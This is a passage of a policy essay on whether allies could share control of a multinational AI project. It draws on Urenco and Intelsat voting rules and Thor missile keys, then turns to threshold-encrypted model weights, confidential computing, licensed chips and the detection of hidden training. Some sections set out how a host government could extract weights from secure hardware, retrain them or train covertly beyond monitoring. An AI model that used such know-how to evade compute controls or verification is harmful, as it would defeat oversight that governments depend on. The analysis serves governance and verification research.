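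In November several newspapers reported that the German government planned to buy out the two utilities for about 4 billion euros, which would value all of Urenco at about 12 billion. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) cites a *Handelsblatt* report, based on government sources, that the aim was to secure European control of a strategically important company with a central role in Britain's nuclear deterrent. *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (taz, 2026) suggests that the government wanted Urenco partly for military purposes. *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that critics attacked the purchase as a step into the nuclear arms race.

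The purchase would give the German government a shareholder's votes. It could then instruct its own representatives to oppose centrifuges for a British military plant, instead of persuading two energy companies to do so. But the reported motive for the purchase gives little reason to expect the government to use its votes this way.

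## Intelsat: can votes and shares bind the strongest member?

Urenco's three founding partners were similarly powerful, and each had a veto. In Intelsat, the United States began with 61 percent of the votes, managed the satellites through an American company and had the only Western rockets that could launch them. If voting rules restrained the United States despite these advantages, they might also restrain it in an AI project modelled on Intelsat.

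### Why the United States did not build alone

In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race, and in May he committed the country to a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The Soviet Union was ahead overall, but the United States led in communications satellites, so it could succeed there quickly.

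Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built the first international satellite system, according to Forethought. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so its network would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations. Most international calls ran between the United States and Europe, which gave AT&T little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did. It came to prefer geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Joint ownership with foreigners was therefore also a way to keep one American company from controlling the technology.

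A 1962 act provided for a new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) dates its founding to 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest, while the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares. Two months later, governments signed agreements that estimated the cost of the whole satellite system at the same amount, so the United States did not need its allies' money.

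But it did need their cooperation. Foreign governments controlled the territory at the other end of every international call. The system also needed radio frequencies, and the international body that allocated them gave each country one vote. An American position paper of February 1964, published in the US State Department's collection of declassified documents *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, calls some European participation desirable for commercial reasons too. It considers renting channels to the Europeans, which would have kept "maximum managerial control" in the United States. But after Britain signalled that it might invest, other European governments also became interested in owning part of the system, and American officials prepared to offer them shares.

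### Why Europe accepted American terms

The European governments had no communications satellites and no rockets to launch them. According to the American paper, they would need several years to launch even one satellite, and many more to build a competing system. The paper said American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years. The Europeans knew this, and the paper predicted that they would accept American management at first if they got assurances about later arrangements.

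The Europeans improved their position by negotiating as a group. COMSAT wanted to talk to each government separately, but in March 1964 the European conference of 22 governments replied that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans gave way. They had already insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the talks as a counterweight, and these three countries later mattered a great deal in the voting rules.

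Under the interim agreements of 1964, Europe got access to the technology, a share of the ownership and a promise that the terms would be temporary. All sides expected Europe to be stronger when they negotiated the permanent agreements, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Forethought thinks the United States was willing to trade later influence for control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

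### Votes by telephone traffic

Each member of Intelsat had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places like Hawaii and Guam. At a meeting in Geneva in June 1964, Soviet officials complained about American majority control. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

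The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the quotas in an annex. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. The European members together had 30.5 percent.

Later members could take at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. At the lowest, the American quota would be 83 percent of its initial 61.0 percent, or 50.6 percent, which was still a majority. Forethought gives the starting quota as 60.1 percent and the minimum as 50.5, but a quota of 60.1 would have fallen to 49.9, just below half.

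A simple majority decided ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Its partners could stop it only by staying away, because a meeting also required other members with at least 8.5 votes between them. Europe could have prevented a meeting only if all its members and at least one of Canada, Australia and Japan stayed away.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger majority, with votes in favour exceeding the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges, the financial terms for later members and COMSAT's pay as manager. The United States, the largest member, started with 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had 39 between them, so none could pass without the United States, and the United States needed partners with at least 12.5 votes.

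For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 extra votes if the members had not agreed within 60 days. This applied only to the choice of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, and only for the first satellites and those that would provide basic global coverage.

| Partners voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough in the first 60 days (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
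|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No |
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

During the first 60 days, a united Europe could block any of the fourteen kinds of decision, because Canada, Australia and Japan could not give the United States enough votes. Europe could spare fewer than four of its 30.5 votes, so the block would fail if Britain, France or West Germany voted with the United States. After 60 days, the United States needed 8.5 votes from other members to proceed with the early satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so Europe would have had to win over one of them to block the satellites. Britain's quota was a tenth of a point too small for the United States to proceed with British support alone. The negotiators very probably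 chose these numbers with particular coalitions in mind.

The rules therefore gave the allies the weakest protection on the decisions that would shape the system most. Europe had time to object to the first generation of satellites but could not block it indefinitely. For later satellites, the higher requirement stayed in force no matter how long the members argued.

Europe's veto also weakened as Intelsat grew, because the requirement stayed at 12.5 votes while the founders' quotas shrank. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, they could have joined Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the votes it needed without any from Europe. Sebesta's chapter in a NASA history edited by Butrica (1997) puts the American share of the capital at 52 percent by 1972, which suggests newcomers held roughly 15 percent by then, well above that threshold.

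The list of fourteen left out two important powers, approving individual ground stations and dividing up satellite capacity. Both needed only a simple majority, although general standards for ground stations had to meet the higher requirement. In principle, the United States could therefore have refused a country access to the satellites without anyone else's agreement. The treaty's preamble promised non-discriminatory access, but the voting rules did not guarantee it.

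According to Forethought, the members took most decisions unanimously. That may mean the United States compromised to avoid votes, or that its partners did not bother to force votes they would lose. Either way, the members would have had their voting shares in mind when they negotiated.

### COMSAT as voter and manager

COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system. As manager, it recommended the type of satellite, prepared the budgets, selected most contractors and operated the satellites. The members' committee set general policy and could give COMSAT specific instructions, but the treaty named COMSAT as manager, so the committee could not vote to replace it.

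The partners' main check on COMSAT was that it needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000, one of the fourteen important decisions. But a group that can only refuse proposals has much less influence than whoever writes them. COMSAT had the engineers, and technicians nominated by other members could help assess designs only if COMSAT agreed. It had also ordered Early Bird, the first satellite, before the governments signed anything. The agreements exempted existing contracts from the new rules and required the members to pay their share of the cost.

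Contracts went to the bidder with the best equipment at the best price. COMSAT had to spread the work among member countries in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American companies had a long lead, so comparable foreign bids were rare. By 1972, according to Sebesta's chapter in Butrica's book, Intelsat was spending 92 percent of its money in the United States, far more than the American share of the capital. The rule probably produced satellites faster and more cheaply than a quota system would have, but it did little to help European industry catch up.

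Members did get technical knowledge. Contractors normally had to disclose inventions and data that came directly from Intelsat's work, and companies in every member country could use them without paying royalties. This was far more open than Urenco's black boxes. However, companies could use the knowledge only for Intelsat's own satellites, so a European company could learn to supply parts for the joint system but had no right to use what it learned to build a rival. The rule also did not cover rockets.

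### What the members never controlled

The US Defense Department also hoped to use Intelsat's satellites. In early 1964 it was negotiating with COMSAT over a shared system in which up to half the capacity would serve the American government. When American officials explained this in Europe, the European conference called it "a political non-starter", according to US State Department documents. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military.

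The plan had critics in Washington too. Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on military operations, saw little technical or financial advantage in it and wanted the armed forces to build their own system without delay. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that it would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The armed forces ended up with separate satellites, and Europe's objections were only part of the reason.

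The Europeans had kept the American military out of Intelsat, but this gave them no say over American military satellites. The permanent agreement later explicitly excluded separate satellites used solely for national security. Even though the most sensitive communications stayed outside Intelsat, American export rules made it hard for the organisation to get technical information that came from military programmes.

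Intelsat did not control the rockets either, so its members could vote for a launch but depended on the United States to carry it out. In 1965 the American government decided not to help other countries develop or launch communications satellites outside Intelsat's rules. This policy gave it a way to stop rivals without a vote, which became more important after the United States began to lose influence inside the organisation.

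### The permanent agreements

The interim treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which were supposed to take effect by January 1970. The conference opened in February 1969 and agreed on a text in May 1971. Enough members had signed by the end of 1972, and the agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late.

In the new treaty, INTELSAT (1971), a Board of Governors replaced the interim committee. Members' investments and votes still followed their use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. If the governors could not agree unanimously, an important decision could pass in either of two ways:

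- at least four governors voted for it, and together they had two thirds of the votes
- all the governors except three voted for it, however many votes they had

The first rule alone would have left the United States with a veto, because its 40 percent share was more than a third. The second rule removed that veto. On a board of 24, for example, 21 governors could overrule the United States and two allies, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. To pass one, it needed at least three other governors with enough votes between them to bring the total to two thirds.

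In October 1968 a group of European governments demanded that the two or three largest investors never be able to "prevent or impose a decision", and they got almost exactly that. The requirement that at least four governors agree stops the three largest members from imposing a decision, and the all-but-three rule stops them from preventing one.

In two other bodies, one for governments and one for the organisations that held the shares, each member had one vote. The board kept the larger powers of running the system. For the most part, the assembly of governments could only recommend general policy, although it did decide on amendments and confirm the choice of director general.

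COMSAT lost management of Intelsat's satellites gradually. A contract kept it as manager for six years, until 1979. At first Intelsat had only a secretary general, who could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise COMSAT. A director general with authority over COMSAT had to take office by the end of 1976.

#### Permission to compete

The interim agreements had assumed a single global system. The new treaty allowed members to set up separate systems for international calls, but they first had to consult the assembly of governments. The assembly would consider whether the new satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether they would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". It would issue a recommendation within six months, but the treaty did not make the recommendation binding.

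The United States could still make Intelsat's findings binding on anyone who needed an American rocket. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the Europeans that the United States would launch their regional satellites unless Intelsat's members found against them. COMSAT objected, and early in 1971 Johnson replied to its concerns about launching other countries' regional satellites (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). That February he tightened the condition, telling the Europeans that the United States would launch a satellite only if two thirds of the members supported it. Sebesta attributes the change to pressure from COMSAT and the American aerospace industry.

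The United States launched Symphonie, an experimental French and West German communications satellite, in 1974, but only after the two governments had confirmed that it was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever entered regular service. By then the Europeans had decided to build their own rocket, Ariane, which was ready in 1979. American restrictions were one of several reasons for that decision. Control of the rockets had given the United States more power than its votes did, but using that control encouraged the Europeans to end their dependence on American rockets.

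### Why the United States gave up its veto

The prior commitment to renegotiate obliged the United States to hold a conference, but not to make any particular concessions there. The treaty required only that all parties have a chance to contribute to general policy, which was possible even with an American veto. It even listed making the interim arrangements permanent as an option. The interim agreements stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so delay favoured the United States.

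Even so, American officials had decided before the conference that they could not keep the veto. In the internal briefing papers *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, Doyle and Miller (1968) wrote that permanent arrangements with an American veto were "not obtainable" because the Europeans and others would object too strongly. They discussed what to ask for in exchange, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for some years. The six-year contract looks like what the Americans got in exchange, though the papers cannot prove it.

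They also expected the loss to matter little. If the treaty only stopped any two members from blocking a decision, they thought the United States "almost certainly could always find" two others unwilling to overrule it on something important. They preferred such a rule to a cut in American voting power, which would also make it harder to get things done. The final agreement went further than they wanted on both points, stopping any three members from blocking a decision and capping the American vote at 40 percent instead of the 50 percent the United States had proposed.

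Dependence on foreign ground stations is a plausible explanation for these concessions, but Doyle and Miller did not mention the stations when they discussed the veto. They recorded arguments that a veto would alienate the Europeans and Latin Americans and discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. They also wanted to avoid making Intelsat look like an exclusive club dominated by the United States. For the same reason, they recommended giving each of the 63 member governments one vote at the conference, with a two-thirds majority for decisions on the text. Once the United States had accepted such a rule, its telephone traffic gave it no advantage in those votes. The need for ground stations was part of a wider need for willing members, since a global network loses much of its value if countries stay out.

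The shrinking US technical lead explains less. The European Space Agency states in a history of its satellite programme that the United States still controlled the technology in the early 1970s. Europe had no working rocket of its own for such satellites when the negotiators agreed on the text. The expectation that the lead would shrink may still have mattered, because a government that expects to become weaker has a reason to settle early.

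So the need for broad membership was probably the main reason the United States conceded, and the commitment to renegotiate set the deadline. The concession was real, but it came after the members had chosen the technology and completed global coverage. A country that expected its lead to grow might refuse a similar deadline, or sign and then use the interim terms to delay.

### Rivals and privatisation

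Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, dates from 1971 and stayed small. But Intelsat's members also built their own satellite systems outside it. Canada launched the first domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States launched one in 1974. Eutelsat, the European regional system, began operating in 1982 and launched its first satellite the next year.

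In 1983, American companies applied to compete with Intelsat, and President Reagan allowed competition in 1984. Intelsat's 1973 rules could stop the United States from imposing a satellite on Intelsat or blocking one, but they could not make the country use Intelsat. Other members could recommend against a competing system, but the United States could still license it and remain a member. Leaving was also easy. The UN Treaty Series records that Taiwan gave notice in September 1976 and was out three months later.

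The partners' control was therefore strongest over what Intelsat bought and how it ran its own satellites. That control was valuable while the members had no good alternative to Intelsat, but each new alternative made it less valuable, even if no one broke the treaty or changed a vote.

Competition was especially damaging because Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. When rivals forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them for poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and during the 1990s Intelsat lost most of its ordinary telephone business to cables. It turned to other services and to regions that cables did not reach.

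By then the rich members had little reason to keep a shared system that mainly benefited others. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies, a Dutch company that would compete with it, and in 2001 Intelsat itself became a private company. Forethought adds that the end of the Cold War had made the United States care much less about using satellites to win over developing countries, which had been a large part of why it shared them.

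## Can AI models be kept under a joint lock?

Intelsat's members had votes but no lock, and Britain had a key to the Thor missiles. Forethought proposes giving the partners in an AI project both votes and a key, so that they would still have the key if the United States ignored their votes.

A lock is useful only on something a partner cannot do without. For a nuclear missile that was the warhead, and for enriched uranium it was the centrifuge. For AI it could be the model weights, the compute, or the knowledge of how to train a model.

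### Splitting a key nine ways

The weights are a file, so a project can encrypt them. Under Forethought's plan, six of the nine founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the file. The standard tool for this is a threshold scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The idea comes from school geometry, where two points fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and two people each know a different point elsewhere on the line. Together they can draw the line and read off the secret. Either person alone has only one point, and a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. To require six people instead of two, the scheme uses a curve that takes six points to fix.

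Suppose the secret is 7. To keep the numbers small, every sum in this example keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 12 becomes 1 and 22 becomes 0. A computer picks five random numbers, here 3, 4, 5, 1 and 2, and uses them to build a curve that starts from the secret:

7 + 3x + 4x² + 5x³ + x⁴ + 2x⁵

It then numbers the founders from 1 to 9 and gives each one the value of the curve at its own number.

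| Founder | Number (x) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0 |
| Britain | 2 | 6 |
| Canada | 3 | 6 |
| Australia | 4 | 1 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 10 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 2 |
| Japan | 7 | 4 |
| South Korea | 8 | 0 |
| Germany | 9 | 6 |

The first six founders can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1, adding the results, and taking the remainder after division by 11. The sum is 0 − 90 + 120 − 15 + 60 − 2 = 73, so the secret is 7. Any other six founders can do the same with different multipliers.

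The Five Eyes countries hold the first five shares, which give a sum of 75 without the Dutch share. A Dutch share of 2 would make the secret 7, a share of 3 would make it 6, and a share of 4 would make it 5. Each of the eleven possible Dutch shares leads to a different secret, and all eleven are equally likely. The five governments therefore know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. The same is true of a real key, which has almost 80 digits instead of one.

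In the basic scheme, a stolen share stays valid indefinitely, so a spy could collect six of them over many years. *TeeDAO* (2026) describes versions in which the holders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret, which makes the old shares useless. The founders also would not have to trust anyone to create the key. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites built a joint key from parts that each site kept secret, and all three had to take part to decrypt a result.

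The mathematics is sound, but it protects only the locked file. The company that trained the model had the weights before anyone encrypted them, so the founders would have to check that it had deleted every other copy, or trust that it had.

### The model has to run somewhere

An ordinary computer can run a model only if the weights are in its memory in readable form, and whoever operates the computer can copy them. If six founding governments unlock the weights for one purpose, the operator can later use the copy for any other purpose, so control passes from the governments to the operator.

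There is an exception in principle. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes a way to run a neural network while the weights and the user's data stay split into random shares, so that neither the user nor the model's provider sees the other's secrets. Each side can add numbers alone, but multiplying them takes several rounds of messages between the two, and running a large model requires constant multiplication. The three sites with the joint key got an almost exactly correct result, but they fitted only a small statistical model of survival in lymphoma patients. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls a related method, in which a computer proves mathematically what it has computed, "egregiously expensive" for AI.

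The more practical approach is to make the machine enforce the rule. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes hardware with an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for computation, so even someone who has taken over the computer's operating system cannot read it. Protecting data this way is called confidential computing.

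Before releasing their shares, the founders would also need to confirm what the machine was running, which they could do through attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a version in which the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a key that stays inside the chip. A government that knows the approved model's fingerprint can then check that the machine is running an unaltered copy.

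*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking this further, with weights that only approved machines could decrypt. As with Urenco's black boxes, a host country could then use the model privately but could not read it, change it or pass it on.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, and its makers generally do not promise that it will withstand a well-equipped attacker who has physical possession of it. A host government would be that kind of attacker. Ansari points out that even a state could not take apart thousands of chips one by one, which helps if the aim is to limit how much computing the state does. This difficulty protects weights much less, because one successful extraction yields a copy that the thief can keep. The thief could then train the model toward a different alignment target.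 Ansari cites an estimate that further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to make it.

The partners would also depend on whoever made the lock. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, runs only firmware (built-in software) with a valid signature, which it checks against keys fixed in the chip at the factory. Because Nvidia is an American company, its signature would do little to reassure an ally that feared the US government might order it to sign firmware with a way around the lock. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, letting all the governments monitor production, and taking sample chips apart to check that they match the design. This is a reasonable answer, but it would take years and require a degree of openness that chip companies have so far avoided.

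### Chips that need permission

A lock on compute would require chips to have renewable licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains this idea, known as offline licensing. A licence is a temporary password that lets a chip do a set amount of work. The chip then stops or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. In one design that Ansari reviews, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal speed.

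Firmware would be the quickest way to build this. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appeared to have. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each new chip, which would be harder to defeat. Each block would need a current licence to keep its part of the chip working. Even 10,000 blocks would take up very little of the chip.

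Licensing alone does not give joint control because, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out, whoever holds the key that signs the licences holds the authority. If the US Commerce Department holds it, the allies have bought chips that Washington can turn off. But the holders of a signing key can split it by a threshold scheme, as they can the key to the weights. Any six of nine governments, for example, could then sign a licence together without assembling the whole key in one place.

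Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using signatures like these as a "start switch" for large training runs, so that the chips would start a run only once every party had signed. They compare this to permissive action links, although only one government held the codes to those locks on NATO's bombs. They call the proposal speculative and warn that it would give every signatory enormous power to block progress.

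Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Governments could change the second processor's rules only if certain key states, or a large majority of participants, signed the new version. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could stop the chip if signed updates didn't arrive at regular intervals, for example every three months.

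If nobody acts, chips with a conventional kill switch keep running, while chips under these designs stop because their licence expires. If renewing the licence took six signatures out of nine, any four founders could shut down the whole project by not signing. If ordering a shutdown took six signatures, the United States and any three other founders could keep the project running against the wishes of the other five. Negotiators could easily agree on "six of nine" and only later notice that some meant six votes to renew and others meant six votes to shut down.

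The partners' refusal to renew a licence takes effect only when the current one expires. If a government seized a data centre the day after a three-month renewal, it could use the chips for almost three months. A shorter licence gives the partners a faster veto, but also makes it more likely that a cyberattack or lost connection will shut the project down when no partner intended it. Ansari lists what to do when a signatory doesn't answer among the unsolved problems.

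### What exists at the end of 2026

| Mechanism | What it would let a partner do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold schemes for decrypting and signing | Withhold its share | In use |
| Confidential computing and attestation | Hide weights from a machine's operator and check which model is running | On sale, but not secure enough to rely on against a host government |
| Location checks | Find out where chips are | Arriving |
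| Measuring a chip's power supply | Notice undeclared training | Prototype |
| Recording a data centre's outside traffic | Check later what went in and out | Design |
| Chips that stop without a new licence | Turn chips off by not renewing | Design |
| Chips that need several governments' signatures | Veto a training run | Proposal |

The parts that already exist were built mainly for commercial customers. Intel (2026) advertises confidential computing for AI, and cloud companies offer it to clients who want to keep their data private. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the versions on AI chips could not yet protect a job spread over several chips, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Frontier models need many chips, so joint control depends on this protection working at a large scale.

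Location checks on chips are close to being adopted because the United States wants to use them to stop smuggling. In March 2026 an American industry group that includes Nvidia called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require tracking, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible*, 2026). Congress was still considering the bill in November. Nvidia has since said it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

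A location check shows where a chip is, but it does not show what the chip is computing or let anyone stop it. It also gives the chip's location to an American company and perhaps the American government. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai objects that rules requiring such checks could bring even European and Asian research institutions within reach of US regulators. This works against an ally that wants protection from the United States.

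The switches that could give allies a veto are much further from being ready. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which supports the enclosure design, predicted that a concerted effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still classed built-in off-switches as needing research and development, and multi-signature control of training as speculative, with no prototype. Development could take up to four years and wide adoption another four, so the chips might not be common until about 2034, and people who expect AGI before then cannot count on them.

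A single government can get models switched off by passing a law or sending a letter, and its allies would have no say in either case. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Companies could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was only a proposal in July, but the Commerce Department had already got two models switched off in June by sending a letter.

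### What a data centre gives its host

The partners could get some physical control without waiting for new chips or relying on cryptography. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a data centre from a single point. A government with a data centre on its soil can order the operator to do this, or send the police.

A host country's control covers only the chips on its own territory, though. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. If all of those other countries switched off their chips, the United States could still do a training run of the same size, but it would take roughly twice as long. With the Thor missiles, by contrast, either officer could stop a launch because both keys applied to the same missile.

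The draft treaty also allows the non-American half of the chips to be on a single founder's territory. If that half were all in Japan, Japan would have a strong bargaining position and the other seven allies would have no physical control over any of the chips. An ally that wanted its own switch would need a guaranteed share of the chips on its territory.

As with distributed training, a host with a readable copy of the weights could run the model alone. Licences that need several signatures would be most useful here. They would take away the host's positive control, because its chips would stop when the current licence ran out. They would add little to the host's negative control, since it can already stop its chips.

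### What people know

Neither kind of lock prevents a partner from building another model. Encryption protects only the encrypted file, and a licence restricts only the chips that require one. An engineer who remembers how the team prepared its data and which experiments failed can help train a similar model on other chips, much as Khan helped Pakistan build centrifuges. A rival with ordinary access can also train its own model on the locked model's answers.

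Even if every new chip has a lock, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the many chips already in use will go on working for years outside any such scheme. A country that can make chips could also make some without locks. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a country could gradually leave the arrangement this way, so even rules built into the hardware would not bind it permanently. Its partners would have at least some warning, because it would need time to build up a new stock.

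Rebuilding an AI capability also gets cheaper after someone has shown that it is possible. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so that more actors find it worth paying. Export controls and similar measures delay this for a limited period, which Sytsma thinks governments should use to prepare defences and to control the other things people need to cause harm with an AI capability. The model is simplified and is not a measurement, so it cannot be used to predict how long the delay would last. But it suggests that partners should treat a joint lock as a way to delay the spread of a capability, and plan for what happens afterwards.

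The partners would not benefit equally from what their engineers learned. New Zealand's engineers could learn everything about training a frontier model, and the country would still have nowhere to train one. The United States could use the knowledge immediately, so a lock on the joint model would restrain the United States only while that model was much better than anything an American company could make alone.

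### A copy leaves no gap

The American squadrons that guard nuclear bombs in Europe can detect a theft by counting the bombs, but counting files would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original stays in place. Copying also makes it hard to confirm that a partner leaving a joint project has kept no copy. When the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, it knew that Turkey no longer had them. A partner leaving an AI project could delete its copy of the weights in front of inspectors and still have another on a disk elsewhere.

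Britain and the United States also had to turn their Thor keys again for every launch, so a British government that agreed to fire one missile could still refuse to fire the next. But an operator can keep decrypted model weights and reuse them, so a founder that has contributed its share of the decryption key once cannot refuse later uses unless the hardware requires the operator to get its consent again.

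Licensed chips would restore the need for repeated consent, so a joint veto would work better on compute than on the weights. Secure hardware would also make counting easier. If readable weights never left approved machines, stolen files would be useless without such a machine, and inspectors could count the machines, which are much harder to copy than files. Both approaches rely on hardware that can resist tampering by the host government, whereas Thor used a simpler arrangement in which an American with a key stood next to the missile.

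### Can anyone hide a frontier model?

A strong reply to this is Belfield's argument that frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so a partner that stole the weights or trained a secret rival would find it hard to hide this from the others. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

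Koopmanschap and Barten tested how well AI chips can be traced. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's search for large data centres located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure overstates the problem, because Epoch AI did not look for smaller sites and could trace 15.7 million of the chips to their corporate owners. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025 would fill 66 sites of 10,000 chips each.

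A small hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform roughly 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, if each chip delivers 30 percent of its peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume. It could match the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 11 weeks, but it would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>27</sup> operations at which Forethought's draft treaty would require permission. So such a site is not much of a threat to the treaty today.

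Better algorithms could change this quickly. Ansari cites open-weight models with strong reasoning skills that took a fraction of the compute of their predecessors. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds every year. After four years, work that would now take the hidden site more than ten years would take it about seven weeks. Newer chips would shorten this further, because they do more work with the same electricity. Distributed training would let several small sites share the work.

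Sastry and colleagues argue that although the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, the compute needed for the best model of the day keeps rising, so the frontier stays in large data centres. This supports a joint lock if what matters is being ahead, but not if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, since every such level eventually comes within reach of a small site. Running a stolen model also takes much less compute than training it. A government would need large data centres to offer the model to its whole population, but not to run a few copies to search for flaws in foreign software.

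Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones, because so few factories make chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The earlier governments began, the fewer untracked chips they would have to find later. Tracking would work best if Taiwan took part, but Taiwan would not be a founding member of Forethought's project.

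Being able to see data centres from space is also less useful against the United States, the partner its allies have most reason to worry about. The United States has no need to hide its data centres, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a secret successor to the joint model. The allies would need instruments inside the buildings to find out.

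Researchers have begun to build some verification tools. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where the operator claimed to be serving users but was secretly training a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, for both sides to check later. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but that nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who was trying to cheat. An ally would be relying on the software in that situation.

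## Which AI decisions could a joint veto cover?

Even with a perfect lock, the partners would have to agree on which decisions need everyone's consent. For the Thor missiles, only a launch needed joint consent, and nobody ever had to order one in war. Developers make decisions about AI models every day, and many can't wait for nine governments to agree.

### When deadlock is safe

If London and Washington had disagreed about firing a Thor missile, it would have stayed on the ground, where both governments wanted it on any normal day. A deadlock is safe when everyone can accept the result. A deadlock over nuclear weapons is not always safe, because a country under attack may want a launch that its partner refuses, but this never happened in the roughly four years that Thor was operational.

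Deadlock over an AI model that people already use can be disruptive. When Anthropic's customers lost two models in June, they could still use its others. A country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on one joint model would have no fallback, and a stoppage would do more harm as more offices came to depend on the model. Dependence can grow quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. By that count, switching the agents off would remove about three quarters of the total effort, although an agent's workday may be worth less than a person's.

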